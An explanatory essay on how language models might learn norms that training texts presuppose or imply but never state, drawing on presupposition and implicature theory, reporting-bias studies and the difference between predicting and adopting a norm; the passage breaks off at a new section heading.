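# How language models absorb values that training texts presuppose but never state

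## Presupposition, implicature and the values they carry

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of human writing. Much of what people hold to be good, right or expected never appears in that writing as a claim. A novelist can build a plot around an old man whose daughter gives up her job to nurse him while his son stays at the office, and no character need remark that families ought to work this way. Researchers have only begun to study whether models learn norms of this kind, how to test for them, and whether later training removes them. They can draw on more than a century of work by philosophers and linguists on how speakers convey things they do not assert.

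A *value* here is a norm or preference about what is good, right or expected. A model's values are stable patterns in its choices and wording, and the term doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. Writers *state* a value when they assert it. They leave it *unstated* when they take it for granted (a *presupposed* value) or when readers have to infer it to make sense of a remark or a choice of words (an *implied* value).

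### One norm in four forms

Take the norm that daughters should look after ageing parents. It can enter a text in at least four ways:

1. "Daughters should look after their ageing parents."
2. "Ana realised that looking after her father was her job."
3. "Who will look after your father?" "I have a sister."
4. "He has a daughter, so he will be fine."

Sentence (1) states the norm. Sentence (2) reports that Ana realised something and presupposes that the job was hers, because people "realise" only what is already true. The reply in (3) mentions just a sister, which answers the question only for a listener who assumes that a sister is the person for this work. In (4), the writer uses "so" to present the man's being fine as a consequence of his having a daughter, and leaves the reader to work out why.

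Strictly speaking, none of (2) to (4) conveys the general norm. Sentence (2) describes one case, which could involve an only child just as easily as a family that exempts brothers. In (3) and (4), the reader might supply a prediction (daughters do this) rather than a norm (daughters ought to do this). Swapping a word helps show whether a norm is specific to daughters. If the same listener would find "I have a brother" an equally good answer, then (3) doesn't depend on a norm about daughters. Two texts that differ only in the feature under study, like these two replies, form a *matched pair*.

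### From a missing king to the common ground

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) traces the theory of presupposition to a puzzle about whether "The King of France is bald" is false, given that France has no king. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that it is false because it contains the false claim that there is such a king. P. F. Strawson answered in 1950 that it is neither true nor false, because a condition for its being either has failed. His idea yields a definition in which sentence A presupposes sentence B if and only if B is true whenever A is true and whenever A is false. Suppose that looking after her father was never Ana's job. On Strawson's view, (2) is then neither true nor false, like the sentence about the king.

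Linguists call a word or construction that works like "realise" a *presupposition trigger*. The many other triggers include "know", "stop", "continue", "too", clauses that begin with "before" or "since", and the definite article. Many triggers can carry a value. "Marta has stopped neglecting her mother" presupposes that Marta used to neglect her mother, and so it also presupposes some standard of what she owed her. "Even his son came to wash him" presupposes that a son was an unlikely person to do it.

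In the 1970s Robert Stalnaker shifted the study of presupposition from sentences to speakers. On his account, speakers presuppose what they expect to be in the *common ground*, which is what the parties to a conversation treat as accepted. The *at-issue content* is the part that the speaker puts up for discussion, which in (2) is Ana's realisation. Stalnaker's view accounts better than Strawson's for speakers who use a trigger without presupposing what it usually signals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American general who said in 2008 that he did not know that Mullah Omar was alive, and did not know if he was dead either. Listeners can work out that the general was not presupposing that Omar was alive, because he would have known it if it had been common ground. Similarly, a daughter who tells her brother "I don't know that looking after him is my job" is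 contesting the norm, using a construction that normally presupposes it.

Lauri Karttunen then asked which constructions let a presupposition pass from the clause containing its trigger to the whole sentence. "Perhaps" does, but on his account "told" does not, so "Her aunt told the priest that Ana had realised that looking after her father was her job" need commit only the aunt to the view that this was Ana's job. A novelist can fill a book with norms in this way without sharing them. Sentences with "if" let some presuppositions through and block others. Karttunen's rule of 1974 was that a presupposition must follow from the *local* context, which is whatever people already accept. In the second half of an "if" sentence, the local context also includes whatever the first half has just supposed.

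The rule also applies to "If Ana is his daughter, she will realise that looking after him is her job." The second half presupposes that the job is Ana's, but it can draw on the supposition that she is his daughter. Speaker and hearer therefore only need to take for granted that if she is his daughter, the job is hers. That conditional is the general norm applied to one woman, so this sentence comes closer than (2) to presupposing the norm itself. Hearers sometimes infer more than the rule strictly requires, and theories differ on when they should.

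Presupposition can spread a value to new people because speakers constantly presuppose things their listeners have not yet accepted. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game and counts the current presuppositions as part of the score. In baseball, a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking there does not create a fourth ball. But when a speaker says something that requires a missing presupposition, Lewis writes, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", other things being equal, within certain limits, and so long as nobody objects. He called this *accommodation*. It explains why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd while the reverse order is fine. The first half already introduces the presupposition that Fred has children, so the second half adds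 nothing.

Accommodation happens "quietly and without fuss" (von Fintel 2006, *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*), but not always. In *Presupposition*, a handout for a Stanford course, Potts (2025) contrasts "My dog is energetic", which nobody would question, with "My giraffe ate my homework". Whether listeners accommodate depends on the content and on how much they trust the speaker. Potts also notes that presuppositions can be used to manipulate people, as in a spam email that asks them to confirm an eBay transaction they never made. Experiments are needed to show how often real readers accept presupposed content, but the theory explains how they can. Someone who has never thought about Ana's duties can hear (2), let it pass, and carry on talking as if the duty were established.

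### What a remark implies

Sentence (3) works differently, because no word in "I have a sister" triggers a presupposition about care. Paul Grice gave the classic account of such cases in lectures in 1967. He proposed that listeners assume speakers are cooperative, meaning that they try to be truthful, informative enough, relevant and clear. When the literal content of a remark seems to fall short, listeners infer what else the speaker must mean. Grice called this inferred meaning a *conversational implicature*.

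In (3), the question is who will do the work, and the reply gives a fact about the family, which on its face is no answer. A cooperative speaker would offer that fact only if it bore on the question, which it does if the sister will look after the father. Inferring this from her existence requires the premise that a sister is someone who does, or should do, this kind of thing. The listener therefore ends up with both an unspoken conclusion, that the sister will do it, and the unspoken premise behind it, which contains the value.

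Grice identified a second kind, *conventional implicature*, which comes from particular words and requires no reasoning about the speaker's purposes. Potts gives the example "If Louise is tall and therefore intelligent, we should put her on our team!" Here "therefore" commits the speaker to the claim that height brings intelligence, though the speaker never asserts it. The "so" in (4) likewise commits the speaker to a link between having a daughter and being fine. If "and" replaces "so" ("He has a daughter and he will be fine"), the wording no longer carries that link, though a listener may still suspect it.

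### Three tests, and where they blur

Linguists use three tests to tell these forms apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual results for entailments, presuppositions and conversational implicatures, and Potts's discussion of "therefore" suggests the results in the row for "so".

| What the sentence conveys | Does it survive negation and questioning? | How does a listener object? | Can the speaker take it back? |
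|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Daughters should do it (stated) | No | "That's false" | No |
| (2) The job was Ana's (presupposed) | Yes | "Hey, wait a minute" | Only when the trigger sits inside a negation, question or "if" clause |
| (3) My sister will do it (conversationally implied) | No | "Hey, wait a minute" | Yes |
| (4) Having a daughter is why he will be fine (carried by "so") | Yes, where the test applies | "Hey, wait a minute" | No |

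"Ana didn't realise that looking after her father was her job" and "Did Ana realise that looking after her father was her job?" both presuppose that the job was Ana's. By contrast, "It is not true that daughters should look after their ageing parents" rejects the norm, and "Should daughters look after their ageing parents?" opens it to debate.

The second test looks at how listeners object. Replying "No, she didn't" to (2) denies only that Ana realised anything. To dispute that the job is hers, a listener has to interrupt with "Hey, wait a minute, since when is that her job?" *Presupposition*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, contrasts this reply with the more direct "That's false", which people use to disagree with what a speaker has asserted.

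In the third test, the speaker tries to withdraw the content. A speaker can sensibly say "I have a sister, but she won't be doing it", but not "Ana realised that looking after her father was her job, but it wasn't her job" or "He has a daughter, so he will be fine, though his having a daughter has nothing to do with it."

All three tests give less clear results than the table suggests. Potts points out that the negation test has the form "if this is a presupposition, it survives negation". Strictly, then, anything that fails the test is not a presupposition, but something that passes may not be one either. People often treat a pass as proof anyway, and so count things that are not presuppositions, including the link that "therefore" carries in the sentence about Louise. Potts advises inferring a presupposition from a pass only as part of a wider argument, over a broad range of sentences.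 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise recommends trying several constructions, because they can give different results. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, whereas "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't.

Stress can change the result too. "If the T.A. discovers that your work is plagiarised, I will be forced to notify the Dean" sounds like an accusation when the speaker stresses "discovers". When the speaker stresses "plagiarised", it is much less clear that they believe the work is plagiarised. On one explanation, stressing "plagiarised" marks the plagiarism as at issue, and speakers commit themselves to content inside an "if" clause only when it is not at issue. Ordinary print does not show stress, so a written sentence can leave it unclear whether its author took a norm for granted.

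The "Hey, wait a minute" test works on the reply in (3) ("Hey, wait a minute, why your sister?") and also on asides. "Mary, who is a linguist, will do fieldwork this summer" invites "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know Mary was a linguist", although many linguists would not call the aside a presupposition. The test detects content that is not at issue but doesn't identify its kind, which matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a text contains an unstated value.

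Cancellation misleads in a way that matters more for values, because it can remove an implied conclusion and leave the premise standing. "I have a sister, but she lives in Canada" withdraws the prediction that the sister will do the work. It doesn't withdraw the idea that the work would have been hers, and if anything strengthens it, since living abroad now sounds like an excuse. Negation can also leave the premise in place. "I don't have a sister", given in answer to the question in (3), conveys that nobody is available, and makes sense only if a sister would have done the work. A researcher who finds that the conclusion is gone therefore doesn't yet know whether the norm is gone too.

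### Words with the value inside

Triggers such as "realise" are neutral and bring in whatever value the clause after them contains. Remarks such as "I have a sister" rely on the reader to supply a value. A text can also carry a value through words that both describe and judge. Someone who calls a show "lewd" describes it as sexually explicit and disapproves of it for that. Philosophers call such words *thick terms*, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "wrong", which describe very little. "Chaste", "cruel" and "generous" are standard examples of thick terms. "Dutiful" is plausibly another, since someone who calls Ana a dutiful daughter describes what she does for her father and approves of it as something owed.

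Cepollaro and Stojanovic argue in *Hybrid Evaluatives* (2016) that the verdict is a presupposition, and they extend the claim to slurs. Cepollaro's *Building Evaluation into Language* (2016) gives the main evidence, which is how "lewd" behaves in larger sentences. A speaker who says Madonna's show isn't lewd, asks whether it is, says it might be, or says "If Madonna's show is lewd, I wouldn't like to go to her concert" still treats sexually explicit things as bad for being explicit. The negation or question applies only to the description.

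If nobody protests, the verdict enters the common ground through accommodation, as any other presupposition would. Cepollaro uses this to explain why people who only hear a slur can feel complicit in it. The explanation depends on what the speaker presupposes. Cepollaro prefers a presupposition about the things themselves ("sexually explicit things are bad") to one about the speaker ("the speaker thinks they are bad"), because a listener has less reason to feel responsible for a fact about somebody else's mind.

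In *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, Pekka Väyrynen (2009) asks how someone who sees nothing good in chastity can disagree with "Abstinence from extramarital sex is chaste". If approval were part of what makes that sentence true, the objector should think it false and be willing to say "Abstinence from extramarital sex isn't chaste". Objectors typically won't say this, because it sounds like taking a side in a dispute among people who value chastity about how much restraint it demands. They would sooner refuse to use the word, as Oscar Wilde did when he declined to call a story blasphemous. Or they say that abstinence isn't chaste *because there is nothing good about it*, using "isn't" to object to the word rather than to deny the description. Väyrynen concludes that the approval is not part of the sentence's truth conditions.

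So far this agrees with Cepollaro and Stojanovic, and in 2009 Väyrynen considered presupposition one of several plausible explanations but did not choose between them. He later defended a rival to their view, a pragmatic account in which the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning. It is an implication that listeners draw from someone's use of the word in ordinary circumstances, and it is normally not at issue.

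The evidence does not settle whether slurs and thick terms such as "lewd" presuppose their evaluations. Cepollaro (2016), in *Evaluatives and Pejoratives*, discusses Väyrynen's observation about reported belief: a speaker can say "Pam believes that Madonna's show is lewd" and then disown the disapproval, whereas a slur in the same position still reflects on the speaker. This is evidence against treating slurs and thick terms exactly alike. It is weaker evidence against the presupposition account, because ordinary presuppositions survive less reliably under "thinks" and "believes" than under negation. Felka and Franzén, in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, go further and argue that the evaluation in thick terms is not a secondary content of the sentence at all, though they allow that the evaluation in slurs may be.

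The choice between these accounts affects what a researcher should look for in a body of text. If approval is part of the meaning of "dutiful", then each ordinary use of the word is evidence of the value, and counting uses is a reasonable start. If the approval comes from how people use the word, then counting is not enough, because a sermon and a satire can both often describe daughters as dutiful and support opposite conclusions about duty.

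### Rules that look like descriptions

"Daughters look after their parents" contains no "should". It is a *generic*, a sentence about a kind of person or thing that doesn't specify how many of them it covers. *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (Langton, 2015) gives the example of a father who says "Boys don't cry!" to his sobbing son. Langton observes that he can hardly mean that no boy cries, since his son is crying in front of him, and that a sister who objects that most boys do cry has missed the point. He may be reporting a regularity, a supposed nature or an ideal, and Langton does not try to decide which. In any case, he is also giving an order, and he gives it on the authority of a social practice rather than his own. The example is hard to classify as either (1) or one of the other three forms, because the speaker asserts something outright but leaves the norm unsaid.

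Langton builds on a second example from Lewis, in which a master tells a slave that some course of action is impermissible, and the boundary of what is permissible shifts to make the statement true. Langton argues that speakers with far less power can do something similar, because they can gain authority through accommodation. If someone in an undecided group starts choosing the restaurant and handing out tasks, and nobody objects, that person is then in charge. Speakers can also borrow authority from "what we do around here". Asserting that a practice exists makes it seem normal, but Langton holds that presupposing it does so more powerfully, because the practice then seems like something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A father who says "Get over it, you girl!" presupposes the rule about boys without mentioning it. Langton argues from well-chosen cases and does not measure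 how much stronger the effect is.

In the best-known application, *Scorekeeping in a Pornographic Language Game* (1999), Langton and West argue that some pornographic stories presuppose claims that no one in them asserts, such as that sexual violence is legitimate. In their view, a viewer has to accommodate the claim to follow the story, so the story helps change what counts as permissible as well as expressing an opinion. They think the viewer then carries the new presuppositions into dealings with real women. They answer the objection that this is only fiction by arguing that writers set fiction against a background of supposed fact. Readers learn the layout of London's streets from novels, and they can pick up false beliefs in the same way.

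Heck, in *Pornography and Accommodation*, accepts for the sake of argument that the stories have these presuppositions, but disputes the last step. To accommodate a claim is to accept it for the purposes of the current conversation, and people do that with claims they reject. Anyone familiar with American politics can follow the sentence "Some people have speculated that Michelle Obama was also born in Africa" without coming to believe that her husband was born there. People do often retain accommodated content, as when someone learns from a passing remark how a friend voted, but accommodation alone does not explain why. The explanation must include something else, such as trust in the source. Heck adds that these sexual norms are common throughout the culture, so a viewer has probably met them long before seeing the film. Both points apply to the daughter who nurses her father. A reader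 can accept the norm while following the novel without keeping it afterward, and a reader who does keep it may well have held it already.

### How a model is made

All of this theory is about people who talk or write to one another, and it makes no predictions about machines. A language model is trained by a numerical procedure, normally in several stages. During training it is not in a conversation, cannot interrupt, and shares no common ground with the people who wrote its texts.

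In the first stage, software cuts a huge collection of text, today usually trillions of words and word fragments, into units called *tokens*. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. Put as a formula, it tries to make the following quantity small, summed over all positions *t*:

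L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the parameters and x_t for the token at position *t*. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

The formula does not distinguish what a writer asserted from what the writer took for granted. The tokens in "her job" count the same either way. Training also differs from accommodation in the respect that Heck stresses, because each adjustment to the parameters remains after the text ends, until later adjustments change it. But the lasting change is to what the model tends to predict. A model could learn how a person who holds the norm about daughters would finish a sentence, and show no sign of the norm when it writes in anyone else's manner.

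In the next stage, *instruction tuning*, developers train the base model to answer questions by continuing its training on example conversations, each with a request and a suitable reply. They usually use the same formula but apply it only to the tokens of the reply. The set of examples is tiny compared with the original collection. People write some of them, and other models write many.

In *preference tuning*, a person, or another model working from written guidelines, compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In a common version, a separate reward model learns to score answers so that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then shifts the assistant towards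 answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Other methods train on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Judges choose between whole answers, so if the clearer of two replies about an ailing father happens to suggest ringing his daughter, a judge who picks it for its clarity also rewards that suggestion.

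## Why next-word prediction should pick up what writers take for granted

Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that a writer used next, whatever made the writer choose it. Norms influence those choices. Suppose a writer assumes that nursing an old man is his daughter's job. If she does it, the story can move on to the next event, but if his son does it, the writer will probably feel that readers need an explanation, such as that the daughter has emigrated or the son has lost his job. The writer is also more likely to say that "even" the son helped, and less likely to mention that the daughter thought about refusing.

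A writer without the norm explains and leaves out different things, so the two writers' texts differ statistically even if neither ever mentions what daughters owe their fathers. A model's training loss, given by the formula above, shrinks as its probabilities approach the frequencies with which writers continue their texts. On the first writer's work, a model that expects more explanations when a son does the nursing than when a daughter does will have a lower loss than an otherwise identical model that treats sons and daughters alike. Training should therefore tend to build that difference in.

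This argument does not establish how strongly norms affect what people write, or whether a model learns those norms in training when doing so reduces its loss only slightly, and far less than learning spelling, grammar and common facts.

### What ideal speakers would give away

The most exact version of the argument concerns entailment rather than norms. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is, as "Ana has two brothers" entails "Ana has a brother". A writer who has written the first sentence has little reason to add the second. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that such omissions can be enough to determine which sentences entail which.

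The argument begins with a very simple speaker, who picks sentences at random, with equal probability, from all those the speaker believes. If p(xy) is the probability that a text starts with sentence x and continues with sentence y, then for this speaker x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). After saying x, the speaker can always say x again, because x is still true. The speaker can always say y instead only if y is true whenever x is, which is what entailment means.

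Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so the main proof uses a speaker modelled on Grice's cooperative one, who tries to be informative and brief. The probability that this speaker produces a text z, given beliefs w about the world, is

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

Here I(z; w) is how much the text tells a listener about w, c(z) is the cost of producing the text (its length, for instance), and α sets how much information counts against cost. The listener absorbs everything at once, so a sentence that follows from earlier ones conveys nothing. Under these assumptions x entails y if and only if

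p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side makes the same comparison when the speaker has already said y, so that saying it again is certainly redundant. If the two sides are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. A later erratum added an exception, because a pair of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

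The proof assumes an ideal model that knows the exact probability of every text. Counting sentences in a real collection gives a much poorer estimate of those probabilities. The 2022 paper estimates that counts would support the test for four-word sentences given about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as many. A model can do better than counting because it generalises to texts it hasn't seen. In an artificial language with seven possible utterances, a simple model that predicted each utterance from the previous two distinguished entailing pairs from other pairs better than raw counts did.

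Even so, Merrill and colleagues doubted that language models of the time would pass the test on natural text. The test depends on p(yy), and people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so getting that probability wrong barely affects a model's training loss. The same worry applies to norms that show only in rare sentences, because the training text contains few examples of them.

A more general theorem in the paper drops the assumptions about how speakers behave. It shows that any relation between the meanings of sentences can in principle be determined from exact text probabilities, provided that any two interpretations of the language that differ on the relation also assign different probabilities to at least one text. The theorem does not provide a method for doing this. The same reasoning applies to norms. If holding a norm changes the probability of some text, an ideal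 model's probabilities contain a trace of it. But no model could distinguish two communities with different norms from their writing if they produced exactly the same texts with the same frequencies.

### Real writers repeat themselves

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using four broad collections of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. They scored each pair by taking the logarithm of the left side of the equation minus the logarithm of the right. The theory predicts that entailing pairs will score near zero and other pairs higher, but in practice entailing pairs tended to score higher. The reversed test picked out entailment well above chance on all four collections, though far from perfectly.

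The reversed test worked better with models that were better at predicting text, and it improved as training went on. In one 12-billion-parameter model, the scores on three of the collections rose sharply together after about a billion tokens. So predicting the next word seems to teach models something about entailment, and the mistake is probably in the theory of how people write.

The researchers checked six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question-and-answer site for cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of final sentences were entailed. By a rough calculation, the ideal speaker would write such a sentence at most once in 100,000. About 44% of the real cases were repetitions, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one restaurant reviewer complained at length about watery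 oysters and then added that they were a disappointment.

The test still came out reversed when Merrill and colleagues adjusted it to allow for writers repeating themselves in case readers miss something. They could better account for the reversal by considering how writers explain things. Readers take in a conclusion more easily after hearing the reasons for it, so writers often give reasons and then state what follows from them. This makes entailed sentences more likely than the theory of the ideal speaker allows. The researchers call this account preliminary. It doesn't explain why sentences with "and" and "or" followed the original test, and systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also have produced the reversal.

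The reversal suggests that anyone looking for norms has to check what writers who take a norm for granted actually write, rather than deduce from theory what trace it will leave. A writer who takes the norm about daughters for granted might never state it, or might just as easily end a story about a devoted daughter with "as a daughter should".

### The obvious goes unsaid

Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know already. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term *reporting bias* for the resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". Cyc, a large hand-built database of general knowledge, once produced the inference that everyone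 born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it had on record from that period were famous.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to Grice's advice to be informative and to people's preference for interesting subjects. By the same reasoning, people would assert "daughters should look after their parents" mainly when they expect someone to disagree or to need reminding. Such assertions could therefore be rarer in a society where nearly everyone holds the norm than in one where people argue about it.

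Unstated assumptions can still show up in text indirectly, and the 2013 paper lists several ways. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. The "but" in "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" suggests that crashes usually hurt people. "The tree had no branches" would be strange to write if trees didn't usually have them. "Even his sons helped" is similar, because the writer marks the sons' help as an exception and so reveals an expectation that they wouldn't help.

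Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the language models of that time partly learned the ordinary case and partly copied the distorted frequencies in text. They judged common but seldom-mentioned events more accurately than earlier text-mining methods did, but they also overestimated very rare ones.

Colour has become a standard test because "green banana" is more frequent in books than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that objects with one typical colour get a colour word less often than objects that come in several. The models it tested were no better at naming typical colours than simple counts of word pairs. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*. For 198 objects with a single typical colour, counting words gave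 the right answer 44% of the time. After five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 82% and Google's PaLM 81%. As the models grew, their answers came closer to human judgments, while their match with the word counts levelled off or fell.

Large models can therefore avoid being misled by raw frequency, though it is less clear how they do it. Liu and colleagues point out that a longer passage may mention an object's colour without putting the colour word next to the object's name. The models may also have learned that people who write "most bananas" go on to describe typical bananas. Some texts, if only those written for children, do state that bananas are yellow, so the result doesn't show that a model can work out a fact that no text contains.

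*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found that greater size did not help models that handle both images and text learn what people leave out of captions. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to report that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. In one collection of billions of captions, only about 0.1% described where things were in relation to one another. Models trained on such data were poor at spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events. Extrapolating from existing models, the researchers estimated that matching people would take an impractical amount of data or number of parameters. Captions from people told to include the missing details did help.

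The two findings are compatible if a model's ability to learn an omitted fact depends on whether that fact affects the rest of the text. The caption "At the game today!" reads the same whether the photograph shows 37 people or 36. The usual colour of bananas affects much other text, from recipes that say when a banana is ripe to jokes about blue ones. The norm about daughters should be more like the colour of bananas than the size of the crowd, because it affects who needs an excuse and who gets thanked. This is a reason to expect models to learn the norm, though neither study tested one.

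### What silence leaves open

*Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) applies reporting bias to descriptions of people. It compares two photograph captions, one about "a little girl" and one about "an Asian girl". The second writer thought it worth mentioning that the girl was Asian. The first may have seen a white girl and thought this too ordinary to mention. But "a girl" can also describe an Asian girl, so a reader can't tell from that phrase alone which girl the writer saw.

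In their tests, six language models reproduced this human pattern of mentioning and omitting. Adding a word for race (in three of the models) or for sexuality or gender identity (in the other three) lowered the sentence's probability less, on average, when the sentence was about a woman than when it was about a man. The training formula also measures this probability.

An unstated default can also distort a measurement of bias. In *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained models to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then varied the ethnic group each sentence named. Many of the models wrongly labelled sentences as negative more often when the sentences named white people. The researchers suspect this happens because much English text treats being white as the default and seldom mentions it, so a sentence that does mention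 it is unusual in the text the model learned from. They doubt that the result reflects hostility, but they did not test their explanation directly.

Silence is even more ambiguous when it concerns norms. Imagine two villages whose newspapers never print the sentence "Daughters should look after their parents". In one village everyone believes it and saying so would be tedious, while in the other the idea has never occurred to anyone. A count of assertions would be zero for both. A reader could still tell the villages apart by how their newspapers cover exceptions. When a son moves in with his sick father, reporters in the first village explain where the daughter was, and reporters in the second don't mention her.

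A norm is hardest to learn from reading, however, when people always obey it and never discuss it. Suppose that in the first village no son ever moves in, and that in the second the men are away at sea, so daughters do all the nursing there too. Both newspapers would then report only daughters at bedsides. Unless the papers differ in some other way, such as a remark about a "bad daughter", a model trained on either would learn that daughters nurse their fathers, but not whether anyone thinks they must.

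### "Even his sons helped"

When a writer describes an exception, a few words can reveal a lot about the writer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fifth of the authors in a collection hold the norm about daughters, and that all the authors write scenes in which sons help look after their father. Those who hold the norm write "even his sons helped" in 6 of every 100 such scenes. The others still write it in 2 of every 100, because helpful sons are uncommon where they live too, and people can find something surprising without thinking it is somebody else's duty.

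Bayes' rule states how much each sentence should change the odds that an author holds the norm:

new odds = old odds × (0.06 / 0.02) = old odds × 3

Suppose the author next writes that a son gave up his job to nurse his father. Authors who hold the norm explain the son's decision 60% of the time, and the others do so 20% of the time. The best forecast of whether an explanation follows is an average of these two rates, weighted by how likely the author is to belong to each group.

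| Times the author has written "even his sons helped" | Odds that the author holds the norm | Probability | Chance that an explanation comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 28% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% | 37% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% | 48% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% | 55% |

Before the three short sentences, the author probably didn't hold the norm. Given those sentences, the author probably does, and the chance that an explanation comes next has nearly doubled, from 28% to 55%. A model that still predicted 28% would have an average loss of 0.85 on whether an explanation comes next, while a model that predicted 55% would have a loss of 0.69. Training therefore rewards a model for working out what the author takes for granted.

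Scenes in which the author does not write "even" are also evidence, but very weak. Each multiplies the odds by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, so it takes about 26 of them to cancel a single "even". The calculation treats every sentence as independent evidence, which overstates the evidence if an author simply likes the word. It also works only if the two groups use the phrase at different rates. If people who deplore the norm wrote "even his sons helped" just as often, in exasperation, the phrase would not help identify which side an author was on.

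Models can learn to infer what type of author wrote a text without being told that different types exist. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of claims A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes all of them, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and carries no label. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten claims long. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state after the fifth claim 98% of the time. When he set the internal state to the average for articles by the first type, the network produced claims from A alone in 89% of cases.

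He also discusses an experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews had good or bad ratings. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

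Both experiments support the idea that next-word prediction leads a model to represent the person behind a text. Neither isolates what writers leave unstated, since the encyclopedia's writers state their beliefs and reviewers usually say what they think. Experiments described in a later section come closer by keeping a belief out of the training text.

### Can form alone carry a norm?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) reject this argument, at least where meaning is concerned. They hold that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because they define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what someone wants to communicate with it, and the training data contain only the language. They compare a language model to an octopus that lives under the sea and comes across a great deal of human language, but has no experience of the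 things on land that it describes, such as fathers and daughters.

The 2022 proof partly answers them. It shows that in principle text can reveal which sentences follow from which, and some philosophers regard that as the core of meaning. Andreas answers that people write for a purpose, so their intentions affect their words, and a good enough predictor has to track those intentions to some extent. Neither reply shows that a model understands what a daughter is.

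A language model may not need to understand a value to absorb it, since a model's values are only patterns in its choices and wording. If a model answered every question about a sick father with "ring your sister", it would pass on to its readers the norm of turning to family, even if it didn't understand that norm.

The objection has more force against the claim that a model learns a norm rather than a regularity. "Even his sons helped" shows that the writer doesn't expect sons to help. A child growing up in the first village also sees which relatives the neighbours scold. A model has to find evidence of such disapproval in text, in passages where someone apologises, feels guilty or gossips about a neglectful daughter. Fiction and advice columns are full of such passages, so they probably contain enough evidence for this norm. Text may not contain that evidence for a norm that people enforce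 only with a raised eyebrow.

### Predicting a norm and adopting it

Even if training teaches a model to write like people who hold the norm about daughters, the norm may not affect what it writes elsewhere. A model *predicts* a norm if its output reflects the norm when the context suggests an author or character who holds it. It *adopts* the norm if the norm shapes its output when the context suggests no such person, especially when an assistant gives advice in its own voice.

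The network that Andreas trained only to predict text can continue an article by any of the three types of author, but it has no consistent view of its toy world across articles. In his account, a language model trained on people who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, only beliefs for the author it is imitating at the time.

The mix of authors therefore matters. In the invented example, a model with no clues about the author should write like someone who holds the norm in about a fifth of its texts, and nobody would call that adopting the norm. If 95% of the authors held it, the same model would write that way almost every time. Writers have the least reason to state the norms that nearly all of them share, and for those norms accurate prediction can look much the same as adoption, even before anyone turns the model into an assistant.

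Instruction tuning narrows the range of authors a model imitates to one, a helpful assistant. If the example conversations never mention ageing parents, the assistant's advice about them could depend on which authors in the original collection sounded most like it. If the people who wrote calm, well-organised advice mostly took the norm for granted, the assistant might pick up the norm along with the tone. This guess follows from Andreas's account, and testing it would require comparing models before and after tuning.

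A model can also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, 2026) gave 12 language models everyday problems containing eye-catching but irrelevant details, such as numbers. The models often started calculating and overlooked an unstated practical requirement, and they did worse when there were more numbers. Without the misleading framing, they could often supply the missing requirement. The study concerns common sense rather than values, but a model could also know a norm and fail to apply it. An assistant might say, when asked, that sons and daughters have equal duties, and still put only the daughter's name on a rota for their father's care.

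## How people and models handle presupposed content when they read it

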